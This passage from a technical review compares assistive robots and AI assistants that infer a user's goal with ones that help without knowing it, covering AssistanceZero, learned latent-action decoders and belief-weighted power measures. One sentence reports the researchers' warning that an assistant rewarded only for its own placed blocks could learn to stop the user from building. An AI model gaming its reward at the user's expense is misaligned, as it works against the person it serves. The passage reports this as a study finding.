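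Other systems use the surroundings to interpret a limited input. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) trains a network by reinforcement learning to produce full arm movements from the user's recent inputs and the robot's sensor data. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026), meant for people who use chin or head joysticks, infers which of several objects the user intends to grasp and how. It therefore estimates the user's goal, which latent actions do not require.

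## Combining goal inference with goal-agnostic help

An assistant may not need a list of everything a user might want in order to infer goals, because it can search or sample a set of goals far too large to write down. This may weaken one argument against goal inference, which is that no designer can write such a list.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a building task in Minecraft. Only the user sees the plan of the house, but both the user and the assistant can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, using ten block types (one of which is air). Each correct change earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point, whoever makes it. This is an assistance game, in which the two players share a reward but only the user knows what it depends on. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer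 than 20.

### Predicting a house block by block

The assistant's neural network gives each cell a probability for each block type. This takes 11,000 numbers rather than 10⁴⁰⁰ and is enough to estimate the reward for a change, because whether a block is correct depends only on its own cell. If the network gives an empty cell a 70% chance of being wood, placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should wait.

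The same network also predicts the user's next action, and a tree search uses both predictions to simulate what might follow each of the assistant's moves. The network learns from games with a simulated user, in which the program knows the real plan. The network needs a memory of the game so far, as a version without one contributed nothing to the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users, most of them based on 18 recorded games by five people. Simulated users trained only to earn reward, including a noisily rational one, predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a simulated user that combined planning with imitation of the recordings. With this user, the assistants performed as follows.

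| Assistant | User's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the user's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Ordinary model-free reinforcement learning also did poorly. In a separate test with a simpler simulated user, its best version built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build very little. The best version was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could encourage an assistant to stop the user from building.

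Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided) and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human player. They were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

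The network can represent any arrangement of blocks, so it excludes no goal. But its probabilities come from the training houses, and the test houses were new examples from the same collection. Participants also built an assigned house rather than one of their own design. If nearly all the training houses had solid walls, the assistant would probably fill the gaps in a ruin someone was deliberately building. The experiment is good evidence that inference can work with a huge number of goals when they share a structure the assistant has learned. It does not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant that maximises empowerment.

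Goals outside a game rarely divide so neatly into cells. Several recent systems instead use language models to propose goals in words. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) keeps a set of possible goals and updates their probabilities as the conversation continues. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also uses the person's actions to clarify what they said, and asks a question only when it needs to. Fu and colleagues use a particle filter, which tracks a limited sample of hypotheses and weights each by how well it explains the evidence.

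When candidate goals are sampled from a model, the true goal can still be missing if the model rarely proposes it. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being the true goal, 20 independent proposals will all miss it in 82% of cases. The assistant must also decide when to act on its guesses. *MindZero* (2026), which generates hypotheses from scratch in a simulated building task, notes that acting too early on a wrong hypothesis can bring large penalties.

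### Switching when inference stalls

An assistant could infer the user's goals and switch to maximising the user's empowerment when inference fails. Du and colleagues point out that this switch would have freed the user in their grid experiment when the assistant had blocked the goal. They left such hybrids to future work and did not say what should trigger the switch.

Switching to goal-agnostic help only when confidence is low would miss some of the worst failures, such as when the assistant mistook the napkin for the mug with 97% confidence. It might be better to switch when no listed goal explains the user's behaviour well. Bobu and colleagues' β was designed to detect this, though it may do so too late.

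Lack of progress is easier to measure, but it takes time to notice. With every square as a candidate goal, half the trials in the centre of the grid stalled. If the assistant waited ten steps before switching to empowerment, an average trial would take at least 6.1 steps, while maximising empowerment from the start took 4.8. Switching is therefore faster only if stalls are rarer or the assistant recognises them sooner. The assistant also has to update its beliefs after a stall, because if it returns to goal inference with the same ones, it may put the block back.

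*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* describes SARI, an existing system that returns control to the user when they attempt an unfamiliar task. This is safer than helping with the wrong goal, but it would not free a user trapped behind a block.

### A belief over goals inside the decoder

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) combines both kinds of help. A decoder learned from demonstrations lets the user control the whole robot arm with a joystick, while goal inference keeps the arm near the right plate. The system infers the goal from a known list of plates, but it does not try to infer how the user wants to cut or scoop the food, which is a continuous preference.

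The decoder φ(z, s, b) receives the joystick input z, the arm's state s and the belief b, which gives each goal g a probability b(g). The same push can therefore choose between plates while the system is unsure and tilt the fork once it is confident. The arm's motion is

a = (1 − α) φ(z, s, b) + α Σ b(g)(g − s),

where α sets the strength of the assistance. The sum pulls the hand towards the average position of the goals, weighted by belief. With equal belief in two plates, it pulls the hand to a point halfway between them.

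Jeon and colleagues prove that, at α = 0.5, the distance ‖e‖ to the user's goal g* shrinks as long as

b(g*) ‖e‖ > σ_h + (1 − b(g*)) σ_r,

where σ_h is the largest motion the decoder can produce and σ_r is the distance to the farthest other goal. Suppose two plates are 40 cm apart and σ_h is 5 cm in the same units. If the belief in the right plate is 90%, the hand will come within 9 cm of it, even if the user's inputs are as unhelpful as possible. At 50% the guarantee is only 25 cm.

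The same pull works against the user when the belief is wrong. If the belief gives the other plate a 90% probability, the user cannot hold the hand closer than 31 cm to the plate they want until the belief changes. Their inputs can change it only if some joystick position still moves the arm towards the plate they want, and there may be no such position once the decoder has switched to tilting the fork.

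To prevent this, Jeon and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

L = ‖a_demo − φ(z, s, b)‖² + λ Σ p(g) log p(g).

Here a_demo is the demonstrated motion and p(g) is the share of joystick positions that lead towards goal g. With two plates as goals, the entropy of p is zero if every position leads towards the same plate and 1 bit if half lead towards each. Minimising the loss raises this entropy, so the user can still steer towards a different goal. This makes the reproduction of the demonstrations somewhat less accurate, and λ sets the balance between entropy and accuracy.

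In one test, simulated users reached for one of two cups and then changed their minds. Users who changed late could move away from the first cup only with the extra term. Goal inference also made reaching faster. On a real arm with simulated users, the decoder alone took 45% longer than the decoder combined with goal inference when the user was clumsy, and 30% longer when the user was skilled.

The decoder has no demonstrations for a new goal, so the system converts the arm's position into an equivalent position relative to a familiar goal, decodes the input there and converts the motion back. In a test with a simulated user and a new cup, the final error was about 11% of the distance between the new cup and the old one.

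Ten able-bodied students then used a two-axis joystick to cut and serve tofu, and to take a marshmallow through icing and rice. Each tried the learned decoder and direct control, with and without goal inference. They were faster with the decoder and goal inference together than in each of the other three conditions (p < 0.05). In the marshmallow task, they turned the fork to scoop when they had both, but kept it in a stabbing position throughout with direct control, even with goal inference.

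Goal inference also reduced "goal error" (p < 0.001), but this metric was the distance to the nearest plate, whether or not the user wanted it. An assistant that held the arm at the wrong plate would therefore have scored well, though the shorter times suggest this was uncommon. Making the dessert required real users to reach three bowls in turn, but the study did not compare decoders with and without the entropy term, so the evidence for that term comes from simulations.

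### Weighting goals by belief

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way between goal inference and their measure of power, which counts every possible goal equally. The assistant would replace the equal sum with an expected value under its current belief. Individual power then becomes

I = log₂ Σ b(g) C_g²,

where C_g is the user's capability to attain goal g, and 2 is the exponent they recommend. With equal beliefs, this ranks actions exactly as the original measure does. With complete certainty, only one goal counts. Heitzig and Potham have not tested the idea.

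Suppose there are three goals. One action by the assistant gives the user a capability of 0.8 for each of them. Another gives 1.0 for goal 1 and 0.2 for each of the others. The broad action always scores 0.8² = 0.64 inside the logarithm. If b is the belief in goal 1, the narrow action scores

b × 1² + (1 − b) × 0.2² = 0.04 + 0.96b,

which exceeds 0.64 once b is above 0.625.

| Belief in goal 1 | Score of narrow action (broad: 0.64) | Expected capability with narrow action (broad: 0.80) |
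|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 62.5% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The assistant needs no separate trigger because it switches where the two scores cross. That point depends on how much the narrow action would set back the other goals. If the narrow action left them at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the assistant would choose it at a belief of 44%. A fixed threshold, such as the 80% that Fu and colleagues use, does not adjust for this difference.

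However, the squares make the assistant choose the narrow action between 62.5% and 75%, even though this lowers the user's expected capability. Without the squares it would switch at 75%, and with cubes at 51%. Favouring reliable goals makes sense when the user might pursue any of them, but when the assistant is guessing which one goal the user has, the exponent makes it commit to a guess too early. A designer who adopts the belief-weighted version should probably also bring the exponent closer to 1.

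### When confidence is misplaced

All of this assumes that when the system is 70% confident in a goal, it is right about 70% of the time. If it is right only half the time, the narrow action gives an average capability of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the broad one. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* points out that accurate predictions do not show that a system's confidence is well calibrated. A system that is usually right can have equally high confidence in its wrong predictions.

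Belief weighting also removes some of the protection that the equal sum gave to unusual goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so the napkin would be included. But if the assistant gives it almost no weight, blocking it barely lowers the assistant's objective.

They mention that the assistant could unlearn as well as learn. In a simple version, its belief would move a tenth of the way back towards equal weights after every step. If each input is twice as likely under goal 1 as under each of the other two goals, the belief in goal 1 levels off at about 87%. If the user then stops, and the pause gives no evidence about their goal, the belief falls below 62.5% after six steps and the assistant returns to the broad action. Unlearning could therefore provide the trigger missing from the switching proposal, because an assistant that had blocked the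 user would gradually lose confidence in the goal that led it to do so. However, it would also lose confidence in a correct goal whenever the user paused to rest.

Recent systems deal with uncertain goals mainly by adjusting how much they help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the goal estimate and the level of assistance together. Its analysis finds that assistance should decrease as the goal becomes less certain and increase as the surroundings become more restrictive. Giving more help in restrictive surroundings resembles goal-agnostic help, because avoiding an obstacle is useful whichever object the user wants.

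Users can also catch a wrong estimate if they know which goal the robot has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) argues that the robot's motion may not reveal this. Its study of 25 people keeps the assistance the same and varies whether the system presents its estimate through images or sound, and in how much detail.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) lets the user set the level of assistance at any time, however confident the system is. The assistant influences the arm's direction, and the joystick sets its speed. The user can therefore stop a wrong movement by letting go of the joystick, except very close to the inferred goal, where the joystick no longer controls the speed.
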